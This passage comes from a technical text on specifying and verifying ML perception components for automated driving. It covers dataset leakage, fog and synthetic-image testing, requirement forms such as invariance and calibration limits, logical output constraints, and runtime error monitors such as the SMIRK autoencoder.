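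Lilja and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, measured how much training and evaluation locations overlap in two datasets used to train online mapping, in which a network draws lane markings, road edges and crossings from current sensor data. In nuScenes, 79.4% of validation samples and 85.5% of test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, the shares were 45.0% and 41.9%. The datasets' creators had split the drives by time, but the cars had returned to the same streets.

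The researchers then divided both datasets into separate areas with a similar mix of districts, and retrained the networks. The score of MapTRv2, one of the best methods, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. When they held back whole cities, its average score fell further, to 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2. With the original division, another network had correctly drawn a road branch that was not visible in any camera image, apparently because it had memorised the map of that place.

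Leakage also misled developers about what would improve their networks. Training on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives raised MapTRv2's score by up to 24.9 points on the original division, but by at most 0.7 points when the training and test areas were separate. A team relying on the first result would pay for many more labels that barely improve the network's performance in new places.

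Lilja and colleagues consider the original divisions fair for detecting vehicles, which are rarely in the same place twice. Stop signs stay where they are, so a stop-sign detector is more like the mapping networks. A minimum distance of 5 metres would not be enough for it either, because two frames 60 metres apart can show the same sign. All frames showing the same physical sign should be in the same dataset. Whether entire cities have to be separate depends on the ODD. The detector for a shuttle that always drives the same route can legitimately be trained on that route, but the detector for a car that customers can drive anywhere in Britain needs to be tested in towns that are not in its training data.

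### Evidence for synthetic images

Heavy rain, dense fog and severe glare are rare, so developers often add them to ordinary images. Hawkins's developers use simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, and inspect random samples of the generated images. Inspection finds obvious mistakes, but *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* warns that images may look realistic to people yet differ from real ones in ways that make the test results meaningless.

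Fog requirements can be checked against the physics of fog. In uniform fog, the share of an object's contrast that remains at distance d is e^(−βd), where β is the density of the fog. Distant objects therefore fade more than near ones, so a filter that adds the same haze to the whole image is wrong for most of it. Hawkins's selected model reaches the required mAP up to a haze value of 0.5. If a haze value of 0.5 means that an object 80 metres away loses half its contrast, β is 0.0087 per metre, and visibility, taken as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, is about 350 metres. That is far from dense fog, so a requirement for "high" fog should state the visibility in metres.

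The most direct evidence that synthetic images can stand in for real ones comes from comparing a detector's errors on both under the same condition. Suppose a detector finds 176 of 200 signs in real heavy rain (88%) and 192 of 200 in synthetic rain of the same intensity (96%). The synthetic images are too easy to support a claim that the detector reaches 95%. Even equal rates would not be enough if the detector missed small signs in one set and wet, reflective signs in the other. The team therefore has to compare the kinds of error as well as the rates, and repeat the comparison after a change to the image generator.

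Testing on synthetic images still requires some real images of every important condition, though not a full real test set. The test report should list results on synthetic images separately. Developers shouldn't use the same generator for training and testing, because the network may learn features specific to that generator, such as how it renders rain. Training on synthetic images needs less justification, as long as they improve the model's performance on real ones.

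Other methods can reduce or measure the gap, but they don't replace this comparison. *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving*, a 2022 book edited by Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben, describes two of them in separate chapters. One simulates camera artefacts to bring synthetic images closer to real ones, which improved networks trained on them. The other trains a network to compress images and measures how far apart two datasets are in compressed form. A small distance is encouraging, but only a test on real images shows whether the detector makes the same errors on both kinds.

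### Requirements that are easy to check but do not protect anyone

Abbaspour and colleagues use two main examples to show how to verify dataset requirements. The first requires at least 10,000 images for training and validation, all of them annotated. A set of 11,000 annotated images passes, a set of 9,000 fails, and so does a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 annotated. These cases test the counting software thoroughly. But 10,000 consecutive annotated frames of an empty motorway would also pass, and a camera running at ten frames per second records that many in 17 minutes. The reviewers are supposed to make sure that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, but the paper does not show how.

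A learning curve can show how performance changes with the amount of training data. Suppose a detector finds 80% of signs at night after training on 500 different signs, 86% after 1,000 and 89% after 2,000. The gain halves with each doubling of the data. If this continues, recall will approach 92% and never reach 95%, however many similar images the team adds. The requirement should then specify a different kind of data, such as more distant signs, or the team should change the model or camera. The number of images needed in the test set is a separate statistical question.

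The second example limits the occlusion of pedestrians in the dataset to 70%. For a person 49 pixels high and 16 pixels wide, the difference between 70.0% occlusion, which is allowed, and 70.1%, which is not, is less than one pixel, and no annotator can judge that. A more serious problem is that the limit excludes heavily hidden pedestrians instead of requiring them. A dataset of fully visible pedestrians satisfies it, but a child who is 80% hidden behind a parked car has to be removed. The detector then never learns to find such children, and the test does not count them as misses.

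An upper limit can be reasonable, since nobody can label a person who is completely invisible. It should then appear as a known limitation of the detector, so that the engineers responsible for the vehicle can, for example, reduce its speed beside parked cars. A dataset requirement that serves safety would instead set minimum numbers:

> For pedestrians within 50 metres and on or near the planned path, the training data shall contain at least 500 different people in each of three groups: up to 30% hidden, 30 to 70% hidden, and 70 to 90% hidden. The test data shall contain other people from the same three groups, and the report shall give the miss rate for each group.

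The figure of 500 is a placeholder that the team would replace using a learning curve. A dataset that lacks the difficult pedestrians would fail this version of the requirement, but could pass the original.

Public datasets rarely document whether they would meet such requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues reviewed the publications on three of the best known for evidence of each property:

| Property | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo Open |
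| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness, integrity, traceability, verifiability | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Accuracy, completeness, representativeness | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Independence | Partial | None | None |
| Temporality | None | Partial | Partial |

None of the three publications gives measured label error rates or explicit targets for covering the ODD, and none describes a policy for keeping the data current. The ratings reflect what the publications document, not the quality of the data. KITTI has explicit evidence of correctness because its sensors are calibrated and its reference data follow a documented procedure, but its labels omit many visible objects. nuScenes lacks evidence of independence, and in this case the data do have a defect, the overlap that Lilja and colleagues measured. A project that trains or tests on public data therefore has to audit the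 labels, count how often each condition occurs and keep training and test locations separate itself.

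## Specifying behaviour the component must not show

A pedestrian detector can reach its required recall on carefully audited data and still rely on cues its developers never intended it to use. If most pedestrians in the training images are on zebra crossings, the network may learn to treat the stripes as evidence of a person. Suppose it finds 96% of pedestrians on crossings and 80% of those elsewhere. If 95% of the pedestrians in the test set are on crossings, its recall is 0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 80% = 95.2%. This meets a 95% requirement, even though the detector misses one in five pedestrians away from crossings, such as people who step out between parked cars.

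### From root cause to hazard

Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, describe fourteen "safety concerns", which are sources of weakness in networks that perceive the road. The team works at the supplier Bosch and sorts the concerns into four categories:

- The open world: nobody can describe the ODD completely, no dataset covers it, and it changes over time.
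- Data: test scenes leak into training, labels are wrong, the data are biased, or the development images differ from those in the vehicle.
- The network: training choices have side effects, confidence scores are unreliable, small input changes cause large output changes (brittleness), and nobody can follow how the network reaches its output.
- Evaluation: the network differs from what its developers intended or specified, the measures ignore safety, and its behaviour in rare cases is unknown.

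Abrecht and colleagues use a chain of events from ISO 21448 to describe how each concern can lead to a hazard. The concern creates a functional insufficiency, a triggering condition activates it, the component produces a wrong output, and the vehicle may then behave dangerously. In one of their examples, the training data lack a certain kind of stop sign, so the network misclassifies that sign on the road. If the network classifies it as another sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops and there is no hazard.

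The table below applies this chain to a pedestrian detector, with illustrative cases.

| Root cause | Triggering condition | Error | Hazard | Form of requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most training pedestrians are on crossings | Person steps out between parked cars | Missed pedestrian | Car does not brake | Invariance |
| Network is sensitive to small losses of contrast | Light fog | Detection comes and goes between frames | Car brakes late | Limit on performance drop |
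| Scores do not match the share of correct detections | Poster of a person at a bus stop | Phantom with a score of 0.98 | Car brakes hard in traffic | Limit on calibration error |
| Few wheelchair users in the training data | Wheelchair user crosses | Missed pedestrian | Car does not brake | Minimum recall for the group |
| Many different networks fit the training data | Software update | New model misses people whom the old one found | Car fails where it used to cope | Limit on new errors |

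Two of these chains end in the same hazard, a car that does not brake, but more images of people away from crossings will not help the detector find wheelchair users. Abrecht and colleagues therefore start with causes instead of errors. They do not measure how common each concern is.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, April 2026) ranks five limitations of these networks in cars that can drive without constant supervision. It combines the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard. In the threat analysis, risk depends on an attack's impact and feasibility.

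| Limitation | Example of a threat | Security risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor generalisation | Attacker puts an unfamiliar object on the road | High |
| Poor robustness | Sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | High |
| Poor explainability | Attacker causes errors that nobody can trace | Medium |
| Implausible outputs | Attacker adds an object that makes no sense in the scene | Medium |
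| Poor efficiency | Rapidly changing scenes slow the network down | Medium or low |

The three researchers acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, so a project can use them to decide what to examine first but not as evidence of risk. Their safety goals are also too broad to test. One is for engineers to ensure robustness against adversarial manipulation, meaning deliberate changes to an input that cause an error, but it does not specify which changes it covers or how many errors are acceptable.

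A weather requirement can limit the failure rate, but an attack requirement should limit the worst result found in a search of stated effort, such as 10,000 attempts with a sticker up to 20 centimetres wide. This difference matters because if one pattern of light and shadow in 100,000 makes the component miss a pedestrian, drivers will seldom encounter it, but an attacker who finds it can print it on a sticker and use it every day. Abrecht and colleagues warn that training a network to resist attacks can worsen its performance on ordinary images or under other disturbances, so testers have to repeat the other tests afterwards.

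### One requirement of each kind

An invariance requirement names a change to the input that must not affect the output:

> For a pedestrian within 50 metres and on or near the planned path, the output shall not change when a tester adds or removes crossing markings in the image. The output counts as changed if the component, at the vehicle's operating point, reports the pedestrian in only one of the two images. At most 1% of image pairs may show a change.

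The tester has to count changed outputs instead of comparing recall. If removing the stripes makes the detector lose 30 of 1,000 pedestrians and find 20 it had missed, recall falls by only one percentage point, although 5% of the outputs have changed. The editing itself could also change outputs, so the tester should retouch plain asphalt in the same images as a control. A detector that never reports anyone would pass the test, so an invariance requirement only works together with a recall requirement.

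For gradual disturbances such as fog, the requirement limits how far performance may fall over a stated range:

> For pedestrians 20 to 50 metres away, recall in fog shall be at least 95% and shall be no more than 3 percentage points below recall in clear air. Testers shall measure recall in fog at visibilities of 1,000, 500, 300 and 200 metres.

Without the minimum of 95%, a detector whose recall falls from 60% to 58% would pass. The limit on the drop reveals a detector whose recall starts high but falls quickly towards the end of the range, where a small error in the vehicle's estimate of visibility could matter.

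A logical constraint forbids combinations of outputs that cannot be true. Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, uses the rule that a head implies a person. For a detector that reports both, this becomes:

> Whenever the component reports a head, it shall also report a person whose box contains that head. Testers shall check this before any software corrects the outputs.

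The fourth form limits overconfidence:

> In each partial domain, testers shall group the predicted pedestrians by confidence score in steps of 0.1. In every group with at least 1,000 predictions, the average score shall not exceed the share of correct predictions by more than 0.05.

The limit is applied to each partial domain separately because an overall figure can hide overconfidence in one of them. Suppose a detector makes 9,000 predictions in dry weather and 1,000 in rain, all with scores of about 0.95. If 95% are correct in dry weather but only 70% in rain, 92.5% are correct overall, and the gap of 0.025 between the score and the share correct is within the limit. In rain alone, the gap is 0.25. The limit applies only to scores that are too high, because scores that are too low lead to missed pedestrians, which the recall requirement already covers.

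Even a detector that meets this limit may be overconfident about an unfamiliar object. Abrecht and colleagues explain that the usual confidence scores assume a fixed list of classes. A network that knows only pedestrians, cyclists and cars may therefore give a high score to an object that is none of these.

Rare groups such as wheelchair users need their own minimum recall, just as partial domains do. After retraining, the new model needs to be compared with the old one person by person instead of by averages. Both versions can find 950 of the same 1,000 pedestrians even though the new one misses 50 whom the old one found. A requirement could allow at most 5 such new misses and have an engineer examine each one.

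### What a haze level of 0.5 means in metres

Hawkins states the robustness requirement in one sentence, MLR2, which requires the stop-sign detector to reach the mAP of 0.90 from MLR1 across the same six conditions as in DR5. MLR2 does not specify whether the detector must reach 0.90 at each level of fog or only on average across the levels. It also does not specify how dense "high" fog is, which matters because no camera can see a sign 80 metres away if the fog is dense enough.

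To test MLR2, Hawkins uses a method that Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, developed for image classifiers. It mixes a uniform fog colour into every pixel:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × fog colour

The haze level ε runs from 0 (the original image) to 1 (nothing but fog). At 0.5, the highest level at which Hawkins's selected model keeps the required mAP, every pixel is half fog. The visibility that corresponds to this level depends on how far away the sign is. With visibility again taken at 5% remaining contrast, the conversion is

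ε = 1 − e^(−3 × distance / visibility)

| Visibility | Haze level for a sign at 80 m | At 50 m | At 20 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 m | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 350 m | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 200 m | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| 100 m | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| 50 m | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The earlier stop-sign requirement has the car confirm a sign between 80 and 50 metres away. At a visibility of 200 metres, the haze level exceeds 0.5 over that entire stretch, so the test provides no evidence that the detector works there. The test supports a claim for the full stretch only if visibility is at least the 350 metres calculated earlier. The conversion is approximate because ordinary cameras' pixel values are not proportional to the amount of light, but a project could still use it to decide at what visibility its ODD should end.

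Hawkins also wants the test to show that the component spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but he reports no results for people. The title of a 2022 paper on machine vision, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, is a fair summary of that aim. Testing it would require people to view the same hazy images for about as long as a driver can look at a sign.

A reviewer should also ask what the test measured. Paterson and colleagues tested six networks on 32 by 32 pixel images, each showing one of seven German speed limit signs, and scored them by accuracy. Hawkins calls his selected model "3b", and one of the six networks is called "3B", but neither document states whether they are the same model. If they are the same, the result does not support MLR2, for the same reason that cropped images cannot test SR1.

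The original experiment shows that models with nearly equal scores can behave differently. Without haze, models 3A and 3B had accuracies of 98.8% and 98.4%, but 3B was more accurate above a haze level of about 0.7. Model 3A was more robust to haze on 70 km/h signs and 3B on 30 km/h signs. Both classified an image of only fog as "50 km/h", so their accuracy for that sign hardly fell as the haze thickened. The networks therefore report a speed limit even when no sign is visible, which looks like robustness in a graph. A further requirement should state that the component reports no sign in a blank image.

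DeepCert can miss failures because of how it searches for the limit. It first tests a level of 0.5, then 0.75 if the network is right or 0.25 if it is wrong, and keeps halving the interval until it is narrower than 0.002. This takes only nine steps, but it would miss a failure at 0.2 if the network is right again at 0.5. Paterson and colleagues therefore also used a solver that can prove that there is no failure up to a given level. On 30 images and the two smallest networks, the solver found the same limits as the search. With only 30 images checked, the search could still be wrong for up to about 10% of images (at 95% confidence).

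The solver's results for haze also differed from its results for the tiny pixel changes that attackers use. For one image, both networks tolerated pixel changes of the same size, but one withstood a haze level of 0.45 and the other only 0.23. For another image, the network that was more resistant to pixel changes was less resistant to haze. Evidence that a network resists attacks is therefore not evidence that it resists fog.

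### When a traffic light is red and green

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known test of logical constraints on driving data. It has 243 rules for 22 videos of about eight minutes each, filmed from a car. Each box in the videos has labels from a list of 41, which describe the road user or traffic light, what it is doing and where it is. Most of the rules forbid pairs of labels, such as red and green for the same traffic light. Others require, for example, that anything crossing the road is a pedestrian or a cyclist. The rules permit only about 5 million of the roughly 2.2 trillion possible label combinations.

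The researchers trained six networks on the videos without using the rules. At every confidence threshold they plotted, from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90% of each network's predictions broke at least one rule. One network broke the rules more often than another with a lower detection score (mAP), so a better score did not guarantee fewer violations.

The 90% figure may be less serious than it sounds, because many of the violations were probably missing labels rather than contradictions. A box without any labels breaks two rules, because every box must have a road user or traffic light, and road users must have a location. Most predictions broke about two rules. But all six networks also predicted traffic lights that were red and green at once. A requirement should count missing labels and contradictions separately, because they lead to different hazards.

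Giunchiglia and colleagues tried two remedies. The first added a penalty for broken rules during training. It raised the best network's mAP from 30.8 to 31.8 but did not significantly reduce the number of violations. One likely reason is that training needs a gradual measure of how well a prediction satisfies a rule, and such a measure can count a rule as satisfied when the network's final output breaks it. For example, one version adds up the scores, so if the ten labels for road users and traffic lights each have a score of 0.1, they total 1, and the rule that one of them must be present counts as fully satisfied. At a threshold of 0.5, the network reports none of them.

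The second remedy corrected the outputs after the network had produced them. A solver replaced the original labels with a permitted set close to them, which removed every violation and took about a millisecond at most. All six networks became less accurate when the solver changed as few labels as possible, but accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly when it prioritised changing labels that the network often got wrong.

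Later methods build the rules into the network. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a final layer that assigns zero probability to forbidden outputs and rescales the rest. The example below uses invented figures to show what this guarantees.

| Output for one traffic light | Before the layer | After the layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red only | 0.30 | 0.40 |
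| Green only | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Red and green | 0.25 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Before the layer, the total probability is 0.55 for red and 0.60 for green, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 reports both. After the layer, the most likely output is green. If the light is red, the layer has turned an obvious contradiction into a plausible error that could send the car across the junction. This is why the head-and-person requirement applies before correction. The component should also report the contradiction to the vehicle, which can check such rules while driving.

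A wrong rule can make a correct output impossible. For example, a rule that only pedestrians and cyclists cross the road excludes the right answer when someone crosses on a horse. Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only rules that held for every label in their videos, but the videos cover less than three hours of driving. They had to drop the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, because some incorrect labels broke it. Bortolotti and colleagues used language models to translate written rules into logical formulas. The results were often similar to experts' formulas, but Bortolotti and colleagues warn that a formula stricter than intended excludes valid predictions. Engineers therefore need to test both the rules and the network on unusual scenes.

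Other work on the same videos addresses different parts of the problem:

- *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) counts the share of frames without any violation, which is stricter than counting boxes. If a frame has 20 boxes and each breaks a rule with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, only 82% of frames are free of violations.
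- *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) combines logic with robustness, and checks whether small input changes make networks break rules that they had satisfied. It uses two small networks of six layers each and only part of the data.
- *ROAD-Waymo* (2024) extends the approach to recordings from US cities. Training with the rules took about 2.75 times as long. A network trained on the Oxford videos scored 24.1 for detecting road users there, but 5.0 in San Francisco and 1.4 in Phoenix.

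The last result shows that logical rules can forbid contradictory descriptions of a pedestrian but cannot detect when a network misses the pedestrian altogether, because there is then no description to check.

### Behaviour that nobody thought to forbid

All of these requirements cover only behaviour that someone has thought of. A team that tests whether its detector relies on zebra stripes may miss that it relies on street lamps. Abrecht and colleagues agree that testing cannot uncover every undesirable property, and ISO/PAS 8800 requires only confidence that unintended functionality is absent. There are three main ways to justify such confidence without a complete list of undesirable behaviours.

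Partial specification describes the outputs that would be dangerous, whatever causes them. *Safe AI* (2022) proposes working backwards from the vehicle's safety requirement through the controller to find the weakest condition that perception must satisfy. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 metres to stop. If its controller starts to brake when the reported distance to a pedestrian is 15 metres, perception may overestimate the distance by up to 5 metres. The specification forbids any larger overestimate, whether it comes from fog, a misleading background or a retrained model. It also forbids missing the pedestrian, since the car would then not brake.

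Researchers have developed this idea into perception contracts, which define the set of permitted outputs for each true situation. They can then prove that, for instance, a car stays in its lane as long as its perception software meets the contract. But according to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), real perception software is so complex that they can only check it against the contract using recorded inputs and outputs. Engineers no longer have to list every cause of a dangerous error, but their test data must still contain the rare scenes that trigger one.

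Search-based testing looks for such scenes automatically. Schwalbe's overview includes fuzzing, which keeps altering inputs until one causes a failure, and differential testing, which runs several networks on the same image and flags differences in their outputs. Differential testing needs no labels, so a team can apply it to millions of recorded frames. However, networks trained on the same images may all have learned to rely on zebra stripes, in which case they will make the same mistake and the test will not flag it.

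Testers can use explanation methods to examine what the network uses. A heatmap marks the parts of an image that influenced a detection, and might reveal that the stripes mattered more than the person. Schwalbe also describes a way to apply the head rule to a network that reports only people. Testers identify the internal signals that respond to heads, then look for images where these signals are strong but the network reports no person. This can reveal missed pedestrians that nobody has labelled, but not those whose heads the network also fails to detect. It also depends on someone thinking to check for heads.

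Schwalbe gives no figures for how many unknown failures these methods find, and neither do the recent studies on logical rules. Bortolotti and colleagues compare formulas with experts' formulas, and the 2025 verification study tests rules that people had already written. A project that relies on search or explanation methods therefore needs its own evidence that they work.

Developers could plant weaknesses to measure how often testers find them. For example, they could train 20 versions of a detector, each with a different misleading cue in its training images, and give them to testers who do not know the cues. If the testers find 14 of the 20 cues, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate is 46% to 88%. This result applies to weaknesses like the planted ones, and natural ones may be harder to find.

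Two teams can also search the same model independently and compare their lists. If one team finds 30 weaknesses, the other finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. Together the teams have found 38, so about 12 remain. This estimate assumes that each weakness is equally easy to find and that the teams' results are independent. If both teams use similar methods, they will tend to find and miss the same weaknesses, and the true number remaining will be higher than estimated.

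## Detecting implausible inputs and outputs while driving

Weaknesses that testing missed will first appear on the road, where there are no labels to check outputs against. A runtime monitor therefore has to infer errors from indirect evidence, such as a blurred image, a low confidence score or a pedestrian who disappears between two frames. Because it can miss real errors or report false ones, it needs its own requirements for which errors it must detect, how quickly it must detect them, and how many false alarms it may raise.

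### Requirements for a monitor

These requirements follow from the same vehicle hazards as those for the ML component. In the earlier stop-sign example, the car should have confirmed a sign 50 metres before reaching it, and comfortable braking from 30 mph takes 45 metres. A monitor that notices a missed sign, for instance by comparing the detections with a map, therefore has 5 metres, or 0.37 seconds. The example allowed one missed sign in 10,000. If the component alone misses one in 1,000, the monitor has to catch 90% of those misses:

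> If the component has not confirmed a stop sign on the planned path by the time the vehicle is 50 metres from the sign, the monitor shall report this while the vehicle is still at least 45 metres away. It shall do so for at least 90% of the signs the component misses, and shall give at most one false alarm per 1,000 miles.

The 90% applies to the signs that this component misses. If testers delete random signs from the output instead, they may overestimate a monitor that uses the same camera image, because a sign too dirty for the detector may also be too dirty for the monitor.

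False alarms are hard to limit because most frames contain no error. Suppose the component errs in 1% of frames, and the monitor catches 90% of these errors but gives a false alarm in 5% of the other frames. In 10,000 frames, it catches 90 of 100 errors and gives 495 false alarms:

share of alarms that are real = 90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

At ten frames per second, a false alarm comes about every two seconds. Catching every error would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 90%, but there would still be a false alarm every 100 seconds. The allowance of one false alarm per 1,000 miles is far stricter, since a car at 30 mph records 1.2 million frames over that distance. A vehicle can tolerate more false alarms if it responds by checking another sensor instead of braking.

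Teams also have to decide which errors a monitor should flag. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores a monitor against two definitions of an error and argues that it should ideally intervene only for hazardous ones. This lowers the base rate. If one error in ten is hazardous, only 0.1% of frames contain a hazardous error. With the same detection and false alarm rates, less than 2% of alarms would be correct, so a monitor for hazardous errors also has to ignore the harmless ones.

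### Requiring several alarms in a row

A common remedy is to act only when the monitor gives an alarm in several consecutive frames. The table shows the effect for the monitor above, with 90% detection and 5% false alarms. In the third column, each false alarm has an 80% chance of continuing into the next frame, but false alarms still affect 5% of frames overall. The detection figures assume that the monitor's misses are independent between frames.

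| Alarms in a row | Time between false interventions, if independent | If false alarms persist | Caught errors lasting 3 frames | Caught errors lasting 10 frames | Added delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 seconds | 10 seconds | 99.9% | almost 100% | none |
| 3 | 14 minutes | 16 seconds | 73% | 99.5% | 0.2 seconds |
| 5 | 94 hours | 24 seconds | 0% | 89% | 0.4 seconds |

Waiting for three alarms in a row almost eliminates false alarms caused by random noise, but hardly reduces those caused by an unusual billboard that stays in view. Testers therefore have to measure how long false alarms last in continuous recordings, as they do for the detector's own errors.

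Missing the shortest errors may be acceptable, since the decision software already tolerates brief gaps. The delay is harder to accept, because five alarms in a row take 0.4 seconds, more than the 0.37 seconds available in the stop-sign example.

### What each kind of check can detect

| Check | Example of an error it can detect | Example it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image quality | Mud on the lens | Pedestrian missed in a clear image |
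| Similarity to training images | Errors in snow, if the training images show none | Errors in an ordinary-looking scene |
| Softmax score | Sign that resembles two known types | Unknown object with a high score |
| Ensemble of networks | Object on which the networks disagree | Mistake that they all learned from the same data |
| Conformal prediction | Sign with two plausible labels | Sign for which the network drew no box |
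| Internal activations | Object that produces unusual signals | Unknown object that produces ordinary ones |
| Rules for outputs | Pedestrian who vanishes for a second | Pedestrian whom the network never detected |
| Second sensor or map | Obstacle that only the camera missed | Obstacle that both sensors missed |

Checks on image quality need no machine learning. A blocked or defocused camera produces little contrast between neighbouring pixels. A frozen camera delivers identical frames, while a working camera's frames differ slightly because of sensor noise. Mud stays in the same part of the image while the scenery moves. Engineers can test these checks by covering the lens, but they also have to test them in dark tunnels, where a working camera records little contrast too.

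To check whether an image resembles the training data, a monitor can pass it through a large network pretrained on general image collections and compare the resulting features with those of the training images. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows that a newer or larger network does not necessarily make a better monitor. In one comparison, where 1 is a perfect score, a network from the DINO family scored 0.87. The four networks from its successor, DINOv2, scored between 0.60 and 0.70, and the smallest of them scored highest.

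### An autoencoder that rejected a construction worker

Another way to measure similarity is with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It learns to do this for the training images, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar ones poorly. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) tests one in SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a camera-based detector checks whether the object is a pedestrian. If it detects one, the autoencoder examines the image, and rules exclude impossible cases such as flying pedestrians. The car brakes only if the detection passes these checks.

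The monitor must "reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data". This requirement is meant to prevent unnecessary braking, which the team rated as very hard for people to control. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake.

The autoencoder compresses its input by 97% and rejects it if the mean squared difference between the input and its reconstruction exceeds 0.004. When Borg and colleagues gave it the whole camera frame, it showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but small objects changed the overall error too little. They therefore gave it only the contents of the detected box, stretched to the average proportions of a pedestrian. It still mixed up people and cylinders at close range, so they switched it off below 10 metres.

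The component was tested first on internal test data, then on verification data that the developers had not used. The images show either a pedestrian or a simple shape, such as a cone or a pyramid. The table gives the results within 80 metres.

| | Internal test, without monitor | With monitor | Verification, without monitor | With monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False detections | 444 | 13 | 330 | 23 |
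| Missed pedestrians | 173 | 193 | 210 | 2,972 |

On the internal data, the monitor removed 431 false detections and 20 correct ones. On the verification data, it removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones, or about nine correct detections for each false one. All 2,762 were pedestrians within 50 metres. The ratio would be better on a road where most objects are not pedestrians, since 97% of the verification images showed a pedestrian.

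The verification data contained a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 lost detections. The people in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so the autoencoder probably rejected correct detections of him because his work clothes were unfamiliar.

Borg and colleagues concluded that the component met all its requirements. The miss rate within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2% but stayed below the limit of 7%. However, another requirement allows at most 1% of five-frame sequences to have more than one frame in which the component misses a pedestrian. With the monitor, the figure was 2.3%, but the team compared it with a limit of 3%.

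SMIRK also keeps rejecting an object after a single alarm, instead of requiring the alarm to persist. The autoencoder rejected the construction worker in 3.8% of the frames in which the detector had found him. If these rejections were independent, the probability of at least one rejection in 20 frames would be 54%. In 25 simulated drives towards pedestrians, the car always braked in the first frame in which the radar predicted a collision within four seconds, so the drives did not test the effect of a later rejection. The car never braked for the simple shapes.

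The autoencoder checks only objects that the detector has reported, so it cannot find pedestrians the detector missed. This limitation is easier to accept in a driver assistance system than in a car without an attentive driver.

### Uncertainty estimates

Many classifiers convert their raw outputs z into scores that add up to 1, using the softmax formula:

score of class k = e^(zₖ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

If the raw outputs for "stop", "give way" and "speed limit" are 4, 2 and 1, softmax converts them to scores of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The simplest uncertainty monitor gives an alarm when the highest score is below a threshold, such as 0.7. But raw outputs of −4, −6 and −7 produce the same scores, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Some monitors therefore use the energy score, which is based on the logarithm of Σ e^(zⱼ), where the zⱼ are the raw outputs. The logarithm is 4.2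 in the first case and −3.8 in the second, so it also reflects the overall level of the raw outputs.

An unknown object can still get a high score on either measure, the same weakness that Abrecht and colleagues described for ordinary confidence scores. A familiar but ambiguous image can also get a low score, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

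An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately for the same task, and the monitor gives an alarm when their outputs differ. Five networks need about five times the computing power of one. *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) describes a variant that needs only one trained network. The software processes the same image several times, each time with different parts of the network switched off, and measures how much the output changes. Li and colleagues argue that ensembles do not solve the problem of unknown objects, because the networks differ only in which known label they assign.

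Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. Suppose a team has 999 labelled signs that the network was not trained on. For each sign, the team records the score the network gave the correct label, and the 50th-lowest score is 0.12. In the vehicle, the software keeps every label scoring at least 0.12. The resulting set contains the correct label for at least 95% of new signs on average. If an image leaves both "stop" and "give way" in the set, the monitor reports that the label is uncertain.

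The guarantee holds only on average, and only if the new signs come from the same conditions as the 999. As with calibration, the overall figure can be good while the figure for rain is poor, so a project would have to calculate the threshold separately for each partial domain.

### Checks on internal activations

A network's internal signals, or activations, contain more information than its final scores. A monitor can store their typical values for each class and measure how far a new input lies from them. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much each signal normally varies. For two independent signals, it is

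distance = √( ((x₁ − mean₁) / sd₁)² + ((x₂ − mean₂) / sd₂)² )

where sd is the standard deviation. If both signals are 1 above their means, but the first normally varies by 1 and the second by only 0.2, the distance is √(1² + 5²) = 5.1, almost entirely because of the second signal. A simpler monitor, called Outside-the-Box, stores the range of each signal and gives an alarm when a value falls outside it.

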